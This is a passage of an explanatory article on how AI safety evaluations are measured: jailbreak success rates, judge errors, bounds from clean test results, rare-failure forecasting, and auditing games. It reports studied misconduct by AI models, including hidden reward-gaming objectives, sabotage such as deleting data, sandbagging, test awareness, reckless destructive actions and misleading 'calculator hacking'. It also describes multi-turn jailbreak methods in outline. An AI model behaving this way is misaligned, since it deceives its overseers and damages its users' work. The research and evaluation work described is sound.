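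Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many did not clearly call for a prohibited answer, which is a simpler explanation for many of the results than very unsafe models. The adult-content category included questions about how to use dating apps successfully and how subscriptions to adult websites work, which a model could answer without violating any reasonable reading of the companies' policies. For the ten requests about political activities, Chu's team had reported success rates above 80 per cent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering one of the ten would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

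With requests like these, a model gets a worse safety score for answering an ordinary question, and a model that refuses to discuss dating apps looks safer than one that doesn't. Adding more requests of the same kind would make the figure more precise but not more accurate. The remedy is to check the requests against a written policy, which would take a knowledgeable person a day or two at most for 160 requests. A high success rate before any attack is applied suggests that this check is needed.

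### When the judge makes mistakes

The judge's errors can distort a comparison even when every request is truly harmful. Let a be the true success rate, meaning the share of goals for which the system really gave a harmful reply. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that it correctly flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. If each goal gets one reply, the rate that testers should expect to see is:

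expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* describes two systems with the same true attack success rate of 0.5, and a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time on both but makes a different mix of errors on each. On system A, the judge has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.76 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.16, so the expected measured rate is 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. On system B, it has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, which gives 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. System A looks clearly safer, though the two are equally safe. Using the same judge for both systems does not prevent this mistake, and reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal it.

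If testers know both error rates for each system, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

a = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 for both systems. In practice, the error rates are estimates from a sample of replies that people have checked, which adds uncertainty to the corrected rate.

False positives matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose a system gives harmful replies to 1 per cent of requests, and the judge flags 90 per cent of those replies and 5 per cent of harmless ones. The expected measured failure rate is 5.85 per cent, nearly six times the true rate, and about 85 per cent of the reported failures are false alarms. Allowing many tries makes a false alarm more likely. If a system never gives a harmful reply and the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless replies, with independent errors, the chance of at least one false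 alarm in 392 tries is 98 per cent.

Several studies of older models show that judges do differ in this way. Andriushchenko and colleagues found in 2024 that their judges often misclassified one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. Their results also depended heavily on which judge they used. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64 and 36 per cent, which reversed the order of the two models.

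The attack method, like the target model, can affect how accurate the judge is. Some attacks add strings of nonsense to a request, and the target may then produce a garbled reply that looks like compliance but has no harmful content. If the judge counts those replies as successes, the attack appears stronger than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the judge's performance separately for each target and, where it matters, for each attack method.

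### Refusals and single prompts

Most studies of jailbreaks treat refusing a harmful request as the safe outcome. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines the task of safety evaluation more broadly, as finding out whether the model did the right thing with a given input, which may mean answering. It covers requests from people who want something harmful, as well as harmless requests that carry a high risk of accidental harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug.

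Bad behaviour can therefore raise a model's refusal score. Business Standard's account of the paper gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide or self-harm, which would score well on refusals but fail to direct a person in crisis to human help. Cybersecurity and biology raise a similar problem, because the same question may come from a defender or an attacker. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic as saying that "an appropriate response is rarely a flat refusal" on such subjects. Anthropic wants models to help with the legitimate part of a request and withhold the details that would make harm easier.

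Anthropic recommends measuring harmful compliance and unnecessary refusal together. Its guidance for researchers who study users' wellbeing, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, counts both as failures and asks researchers to state exactly what passes and what fails. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and for helping with harmless ones. The index draws on four existing public tests and a new one that checks whether a model still refuses under common methods of attack. A reckless model and an overcautious one could get the same total, so readers also need the separate scores for refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones.

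Anthropic also criticizes tests that consist of a single prompt, because a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example, in which a user prepares a romance scam while claiming to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question could be innocent, and only the whole conversation shows what the user wants. Anthropic's remedy is to have one AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point.

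These recommendations come from a company's experience with its own tests, but outside studies support the point about longer conversations. Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL built STING, a program that breaks a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps and adapts them as the conversation develops. They tried 176 harmful tasks on AI agents that used software tools. With some models, the agents completed about twice as many harmful tasks as in single-prompt tests, Petersen reports in *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules*. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI and found none that fully resisted attacks over several messages. The lowest attack success rate was 7.89 per cent, for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses.

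A longer conversation also gives the model more chances to fail. If each reply has an independent 2 per cent chance of being inappropriate, the chance of at least one inappropriate reply is about 10 per cent in a conversation with five replies and about 33 per cent in one with 20. Part of the gap between single prompts and conversations may therefore come from the number of replies rather than persuasion. STING addresses this by measuring how quickly an attack succeeds as well as whether it does, so readers can compare methods at the same number of turns.

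An attack's success rate can depend as much on the tested system's settings as on which system is tested. Cisco tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, since replaced by newer versions, with and without its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before replying. With the same set of prompts, turning reasoning on reduced the success rate of attacks spread over several messages from 88.30 to 43.47 per cent, so a score published without this setting could have been either figure.

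### What a report has to state

For an attack success rate to be usable, the report that gives it should state:

- where the harmful goals came from, and who checked that a reply achieving each goal would break a written rule
- the version and settings of the system, including its safeguards and tools
- the attack methods, the attacker's access, and the number of tries or turns for each goal
- how the testers turned several tries into one result
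- who or what judged the replies, with the judge's true and false positive rates for each system, checked against human experts
- the success rate of the same requests without an attack
- how often the system refused harmless requests
- the number of goals and the margin of error.

The margin of error depends on how closely the results are related, as well as on the number of attacks. The Dreadnode agent ran 674 attacks, but they shared 68 goals, and if one attack on a goal succeeds, another may well succeed too. If the 674 results were independent, the usual 95 per cent margin around a success rate of 85 per cent would be about 3 percentage points either way. If attacks on the same goal always had the same result, the effective sample size would be 68 and the margin about 8 points. Both calculations assume that the goals are a random sample of the harms of interest, but hand-written lists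 of goals rarely are.

A developer who wants to show that a new safeguard worked also has to make sure that the safeguard is the only difference between the two tests. According to Business Standard, Anthropic distinguishes tests that observe how a model behaves from tests of whether a particular change caused the behaviour. If the developer also changed the judge or the number of tries, a fall in the success rate could come from that change instead of the safeguard.

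Testers should also keep every prompt, reply and score. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the records from earlier studies were not detailed enough to reanalyse. With complete records, another researcher could replace a faulty judge, remove the acceptable requests or count only the first try, and recalculate the success rate without repeating the attacks.

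## How much a clean test result proves

Many safety reports rely on tests that found no failures. One reproduced failure is enough to prove that the failure exists, but a clean result can't rule it out, because a system that fails once in a million prompts will nearly always pass a test of 500. A clean result can only put an upper limit on how common the failure is likely to be.

### The rule of three

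The calculation for repeated attacks also applies to clean test results. If a system fails on a share p of prompts, the chance that it passes all of n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. AdvBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A system that fails on 1 in 100 prompts would pass a test of that size only 0.5 per cent of the time, but one that fails on 1 in 1,000 would pass 59 per cent of the time.

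Testers don't know the failure rate p, so they find the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance, the conventional threshold for a surprising result. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained for doctors in 1983. For 520 clean prompts, the exact 95 per cent upper bound is 0.57 per cent, or about one failure in 174 prompts.

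Surgeons face the same problem when they have seen no complications from an operation. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised them to remember the rule of three when they read of a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a complication can be 95 per cent confident only that the complication rate is below about 6 per cent.

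The bound means that if the failure rate were above 0.57 per cent, fewer than 5 per cent of such tests would come out clean. It is not an estimate of the failure rate, which may be far lower, and it does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below 0.57 per cent. To say how probable any particular rate is, testers also need a view of which rates were likely before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for stating that view openly, since upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire when people use them in later decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. For example, if a product has three filters and each passed 300 tests without a failure, each has an upper bound of about 1 per cent, but all three failure rates are unlikely to be that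 high.

Comparing bounds can also mislead, because a system that passed 3,000 prompts has a bound ten times lower than one that passed 300, even if the two are equally safe.

### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

A regulator deciding on a release needs to know how much a clean result favours "safe enough" over "too dangerous". Kaur's preprint of July 2026 calculates this from two competing hypotheses. Under the first, the system is unsafe and fails at rate p. Under the second, it is acceptable and fails at half that rate, since a 50 per cent reduction is, according to Kaur, the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of seeing it from the unsafe system divided by the chance of seeing it from the acceptable one:

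likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]^n

Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety. With 520 prompts and an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who began with a 50 per cent probability that the system is unsafe would move to 44 per cent. The evidence would still be weak if the alternative were a system that never fails, rather than one that fails at half the unsafe rate, because the ratio would be 0.59.

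Kaur then works backwards to the number of clean prompts that a claim requires:

| Standard for a clean result | Unsafe system fails 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of "unsafe" fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Unsafe system passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

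The right row depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, a system should be released only if the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1 to 100. A regulator who starts from even odds needs to reduce them a hundredfold. One who has good reason to start from odds of 1 to 10 needs only a tenfold reduction, which takes about half as many prompts.

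Ruling out rare failures soon takes more prompts than a benchmark can hold. Kaur assumes that a benchmark could feasibly contain at most 100,000 independent prompts. Even at that size, a clean result cannot halve the odds that a system is unsafe if an unsafe system would fail less often than about 1 in 72,000 prompts. For a hundredfold reduction, the limit is about 1 in 11,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular biological or chemical danger falls below these limits, because nobody has good measurements of the rates. But Kaur argues that if a danger does fall below them, developers should stop enlarging the benchmark and look for other kinds of evidence.

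When failures in a category are too rare to test for, a stricter judge can sometimes help. If the judge also counts borderline replies as failures, failures become more common, and a smaller test can provide evidence about them. But that evidence is about borderline replies, and the developer still needs a reason to think that dangerous replies become more or less common along with them.

The same arithmetic supports using benchmarks to test for common failures. If an unsafe system would fail once in 100 prompts, 520 clean prompts cut the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nearly 14. Kaur uses this result to answer critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether, and adds that at this failure rate a clean result is 1.4 times as strong as a single observed failure, measured on a logarithmic scale.

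If the unsafe system fails at a rate of 1 in 100, it should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and the acceptable system two or three times. A single failure is fewer than expected from either system, so it is also evidence for the acceptable one, though weaker evidence than no failures. For 520 prompts, Kaur's formulas imply that a clean result favors the acceptable system more strongly than a single failure favors the unsafe one only when the unsafe rate is between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. Below that range, a single failure is the stronger evidence. These comparisons are about how often the system fails, not whether it can fail.

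Comparing two systems takes more prompts than checking one. If one system fails on 1 per cent of prompts and another on 0.5 per cent, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each system to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With a benchmark the size of AdvBench, they would detect it less than a quarter of the time.

Kaur's analysis is a single-author preprint. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, so readers can check the formulas themselves. Kaur assumes the failure rates because developers publish few real ones, and whether a benchmark looks adequate depends on those assumptions. Kaur compares eight test suites by size, but one measures unnecessary refusals and another is a multiple-choice knowledge test, so the comparison shows differences in sample size, not test quality.

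### A campaign counts once

The prompts in a benchmark can be roughly independent, but the messages in a red-team campaign are not, because each one responds to the system's last reply. If a tester sends 100 messages and the opening idea was bad, the other 99 may share its fault. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial, and a second trial has to start afresh with a different tester and no shared notes. Counting each message as a trial would overstate the evidence from this campaign by a factor of 100.

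One red-teaming campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of benchmark prompts. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign reports harm in an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it reports harm in an acceptable one. If the campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus acceptable is (1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀). Suppose a skilled team would report harm in 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. A clean result then has a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, which lowers the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. For an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000, a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds by the same factor.

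Suppose another team succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 85 per cent of acceptable ones, perhaps because its instructions count trivial lapses as harm. The ratio becomes 0.1 ÷ 0.15, so a clean result reduces the odds that the system is unsafe by a third. Five independent clean campaigns would reduce the odds by a factor of 7.6, which is less than the better team achieved with one. Both teams have the same success rate against unsafe systems, so that rate alone can't distinguish them. Kaur chose these figures to illustrate the formula, and they do not describe any real red team.

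To measure q₁, testers need a positive control, a system known to have the flaw or ability they are looking for. They run the same campaign against it and see how often they find the flaw or ability. If they miss it half the time, a clean result on the real target is much weaker evidence that it is absent. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such systems but almost never publish how often their tests find the flaw or ability in them.

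If ten independent teams attack a positive control and nine find the flaw, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate still runs from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent. A planted flaw may also be easier to find than one that arose in training, and the estimate will be too high if the real target behaves differently when tested. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable. Kaur suggests putting an upper limit on q₀, which gives a cautious estimate of how strong the evidence is.

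### Related prompts and real use

Like the Dreadnode agent's attacks on shared goals, benchmark prompts are often related, because authors tend to write a few templates and vary the wording. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family of related prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound after a clean result then rises from 0.57 per cent to roughly 2 per cent. The higher figure is a rough guide, and Kaur recommends modelling the clustering to get a formal bound.

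In 2023, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response from its model Claude 2 that was more harmful than a standard refusal. It sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers could therefore estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience. In nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found no other harm rate reported with both an exact count of failures and an exact total.

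Larger samples don't help if the prompts are unlike those the model will receive. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that people had put to chatbots. The benchmark prompts had a textual similarity of about 0.18 to one another and under 0.06 to the real questions. A clean benchmark result doesn't limit how often a model might fail in ordinary use unless the developer can explain why the two should be related. But the real questions came mostly from ordinary users, so Kaur's comparison does not show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could settle this, and thinks building one should take priority over enlarging the benchmarks.

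### Forecasting rare failures

The obvious reply to Kaur is that testers can search for rare failures or extrapolate from more common events, instead of waiting for failures to turn up by chance. But a search doesn't give a failure rate. It can also mislead, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, because testers may find a failure so contrived that no user would ever meet it, or miss a real one by looking in the wrong place.

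Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, chose extrapolation. They start from the elicitation probability of a query, meaning the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A hundred failed attacks look identical if testers record only that they failed, but some may have come much closer to working than others. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p).
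2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer queries, for example to the top 1 in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies extremes such as record floods. The theory explains why the tails of many different distributions look alike.

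Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models that Anthropic has long since replaced. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. Underestimates are a concern because they give false reassurance, and the forecast was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method.

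The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even errors of this size were small in absolute terms.

For most of the tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the harmful information, which takes little compute but misses every other wording of that information. They also assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same source, and that attackers do not adapt. The deployments they simulated were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, whereas a billion real queries would be a million times more than 1,000 test queries.

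Later work by Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, studied a related forecast, the share of tasks on which a model succeeds at least once in k tries. They found that the usual method, which fits a straight line on logarithmic axes, wrongly treats points from the same sample as independent and equally precise. They got better forecasts by modelling how difficulty varies between tasks and spending more tries on the hard ones. Their criticism concerns a different curve from the one Jones and colleagues used, but the ten highest scores in Jones and colleagues' work also come from a single sample and are not independent. The improved method still assumes that each try is independent of earlier ones, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from earlier replies.

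Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, replaced the fixed sentence with an estimate of the probability of any harmful reply. They used importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They made an altered version of the model that gives harmful replies more often, sampled from it, and gave each harmful reply a weight:

weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model

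If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as one-thousandth of a failure. Harmless replies count as zero, and the average over all samples estimates the original model's failure rate. With 500 samples, Angell and colleagues could estimate failure rates of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5 per cent chance of including a failure.

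Importance sampling can be an exception to Kaur's limit, which applies to independent draws from the system under test. Kaur says that a method would move this limit if the testing effort it requires grows more slowly than 1/p as failures become rarer. Importance sampling can do that when the altered model it samples from fails in the same ways as the original. If the altered model never produces some kind of failure that the original can produce, the estimated failure rate will probably be too low, and the samples may not reveal the gap.

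Angell and colleagues also showed how much a test with one reply per prompt can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 per cent of the requests when they took only its most likely answer. When they drew 10,000 samples, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 per cent of them. Some of those replies may have been wrongly flagged as harmful, which becomes more likely as the number of samples grows. Rewording a request without trying to attack the model could change the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another.

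The researchers then used estimates from 30 per cent of a set of reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the rest, and the predictions were close. That supports forecasting across queries, but the test was fairly easy because they split the set at random, so rewordings of the same request could fall on both sides. Real users will ask about things no tester thought of.

Researchers have since estimated the probabilities of much rarer events, though mostly on small models. This work dates back at least to *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which found that importance sampling beat an extrapolation from the model's internal values, and that both beat ordinary sampling. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained the altered model for this task and estimated probabilities down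 to one in a billion. They tested the method on two models, the larger with about 2.6 billion parameters, using events whose true probability they could check, such as the appearance of particular words. For the rarest events on the smaller model, 95 per cent of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a second model by periodically shifting the sampling effort towards unfinished replies that seem to be heading for the failure.

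These methods require testers to define the failure in advance. Many also need a fixed prompt and access to the model's internals, which outside testers seldom have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that methods which search for triggering inputs often find none for the rarest targets, so their estimate falls to zero. Without a positive control, a tester can't tell whether an estimate of zero means that the system is safe or that the search failed.

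### Checking forecasts against real use

OpenAI has used real conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, and compared the forecasts with the rates after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write its own. Using real conversations removes much of the difference between test prompts and real use. An AI judge then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their main predictions before looking at the real rates, although those predictions used a method that had been changed after the model's release.

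The forecasts were informative, but on average they were about as accurate as assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model, partly because many rates barely changed. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than this assumption in 8 of 11 cases. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, and calculate that without those differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

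A retrospective test on GPT-5.1, the model that introduced calculator hacking, showed that an automated search of simulated conversations would have revealed the problem before release. This is a small positive control, since it covers only one known flaw that was relatively common.

Outsiders can try a weaker version of this with public data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and its estimates were typically within about a factor of three of the real rates. The errors were about 37 times larger for failures connected with agents and tools, which those conversations hardly contain, than for the other categories.

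The rule of three also applies to simulated tests. If 100,000 simulated replies contain no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. A service that writes a billion replies a day could stay within that bound and still produce 30,000 failures daily.

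## Experiments on whether evaluators find what is there

Researchers can measure how often evaluators find a flaw by training one into a model and asking people or software to look for it, without telling them what it is. This experiment, called an auditing game, serves as a positive control for the evaluators. If some of the models have no planted flaw, it also measures how often the evaluators raise false alarms.

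### The search for a hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit weaknesses in the system that scored its replies, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19 to 99 per cent. The experiment also included no models without a hidden objective to test whether auditors would wrongly report one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set out to address this omission.

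People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. For Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, researchers had AI agents play it many times. Each agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which inspect a model's internal activity. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. The researchers found that the interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to winning, but outside evaluators seldom get either. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate may be inflated.

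Anthropic tested two other agents on different planted behaviours. One held hundreds of conversations with each model and looked for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read. The other was told which behaviour to look for and built tests for it. These tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88 per cent of runs. The agents had different tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they fit the common-sense view that checking for a known problem is easier than discovering an unknown one.

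### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of test cases. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in all, by combining two ways of training the behaviour in with two ways of training the model not to confess it. The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the behaviour each time. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

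The auditing agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with conversation alone and 58.0 per cent with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, then showed the agent the results, without looking inside the target model.

Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped less, and only sometimes. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models. On the two groups with the stronger training against confession, the agent did three to four percentage points worse with these tools than with conversation alone.

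Giving an auditor more evidence can lower its success rate, because it has to interpret that evidence. One tool, meant to make models more honest, often made them admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor spent its time on false leads. In another case, the planted behaviour was faking solutions to programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. An interpretability tool gave a direct clue by detecting internal features related to the format of such tests, but the auditors kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A detection rate therefore measures the auditor and the tool together, and a more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 might have made better use of the same clues.

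Some tools also clearly helped. With conversation alone, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It found the bias in 8 runs with one interpretability tool and in 14 with another. It found it in 15 runs with each of two tools that only sent the model more varied text, so access to the model's internals was useful here but not necessary.

*AuditBench* can't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and wrong guesses aren't penalised. An auditor who reported the same ten common faults for every model would get some credit.

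### Saboteurs, sandbaggers and false alarms

Two other experiments mixed flawed models with benign ones. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a light version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. Anthropic researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits read a selection of them.

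Taylor and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, studied sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test of ability. Their red team trained two of five models to score below their real ability on certain tests. The red team could switch the full ability back on, which proved that the models still had it. The auditors played a practice game against simple models before the final game, in which the red team did its best to defeat them.

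| Game | Auditors' time | What the auditors could use | Flawed models caught | Benign models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues | 2 hours | Automated audit, reading of transcripts | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Taylor and colleagues, practice game | 40 person-hours | Transcripts, prompting | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Final game, first phase | 160 person-hours | The same, plus readings of internal activity | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
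| Final game, second phase | 80 more person-hours | The same, plus further training of the models | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

In the first phase of the final game, the auditors flagged half of the sandbaggers and all of the benign models, so a flag was no evidence of sandbagging. The only one of the five models they said they were confident in deploying was a sandbagger. One of the benign models was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, and the auditors already had the original as a trusted reference. They gave a 95 per cent probability that the padded model was sandbagging, partly because they expected more from a model of its apparent size. The rules rewarded confident accusations, so Taylor and colleagues think the stated probabilities were probably exaggerated.

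The Anthropic audit went much better, but it was an easier test and covered only five models. Someone guessing by coin toss would get all five right one time in 32. The 95 per cent intervals are 29 to 100 per cent for the detection rate and 0 to 84 per cent for the false-alarm rate.

The human reader was essential, because the automated auditor's report and average scores singled out only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had correctly flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but those flags disappeared when it averaged and summarised thousands of transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues add that the averages would have been enough if the benign models had behaved as well as the version of Claude on sale at the time. Readers of safety reports therefore have reason to ask whether anyone read the worst transcripts, since a model with a low average score can still state a plan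 to do harm in a few conversations.

### What a model says and what it represents

Interpretability researchers study what a model represents internally when it produces the text in a transcript. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and some patterns in them correspond to ideas such as a place, a tone or a falsehood. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier. Researchers train it on activations from cases where they know the answer, such as honest and dishonest statements, and then apply it to cases where they don't.

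Deception probes can reveal something that transcripts do not. In the sandbagging game, the auditors found nothing suspicious in the transcripts of the sandbagger they cleared, but their probes gave it raised scores on many tests. The auditors did not trust the probes enough to act on these scores, because the probes had also reacted to harmless verbal habits in a benign model and there was no reliable way to tell the two kinds of signal apart.

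They did have one good check. Probes need their own positive control, just as red teams do, and theirs was to tell each model to underperform and see whether the probe's score rose. The score did not rise for the other sandbagger, so they rightly ignored that probe.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built such a control for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to put a particular symbol in its answer whenever it judged that a prompt was a test, and not to mention testing in its written reasoning. They then checked whether three families of interpretability methods could use the model's activations to predict the symbol before it appeared.

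They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen case with the symbol above one without it. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The best versions of the three methods had median AUCs of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 across four sets of prompts, and on one set all three were close to guessing. Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy setting, because their model relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. The study covers only one model, and the symbol hardly ever appeared in tasks where the model used tools, so it provides little evidence about agents.

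For now, interpretability seems most useful for suggesting what to test. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent found signs in a model's activations that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. Anthropic also uses interpretability to judge what a model knew. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated that it was aware these were transgressions. A transcript alone might not show whether the model knew this or had made a mistake. But outsiders cannot weigh the finding without knowing how often the analysis would report such awareness where there was none.

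### Three reasons for missing an ability

If a model does badly on a test of a dangerous ability that it really has, there are three likely explanations:

- Weak elicitation: the evaluators did not get the model to show what it can do.
- Sandbagging: the model, or whoever trained it, held the ability back.
- Evaluation awareness: the model recognised the test and behaved differently from how it would in use.

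The last two can overlap, as when a model sandbags because it has recognised a test. But a model can recognise a test and still do its best, or underperform everywhere without recognising a test.

The sandbagging game shows how hard it is to tell weak elicitation from sandbagging. In the second phase, the auditors trained each model they had time for on one correct answer to a test question and measured how much its score on the whole test rose. They caught the sandbagger they had previously cleared because its score rose sharply. But scores also rose by 10 percentage points for a benign model on hard science questions and for the trusted reference model on a reasoning test. Neither model had been sandbagging, and their first scores were too low because the evaluators had not drawn out their full ability.

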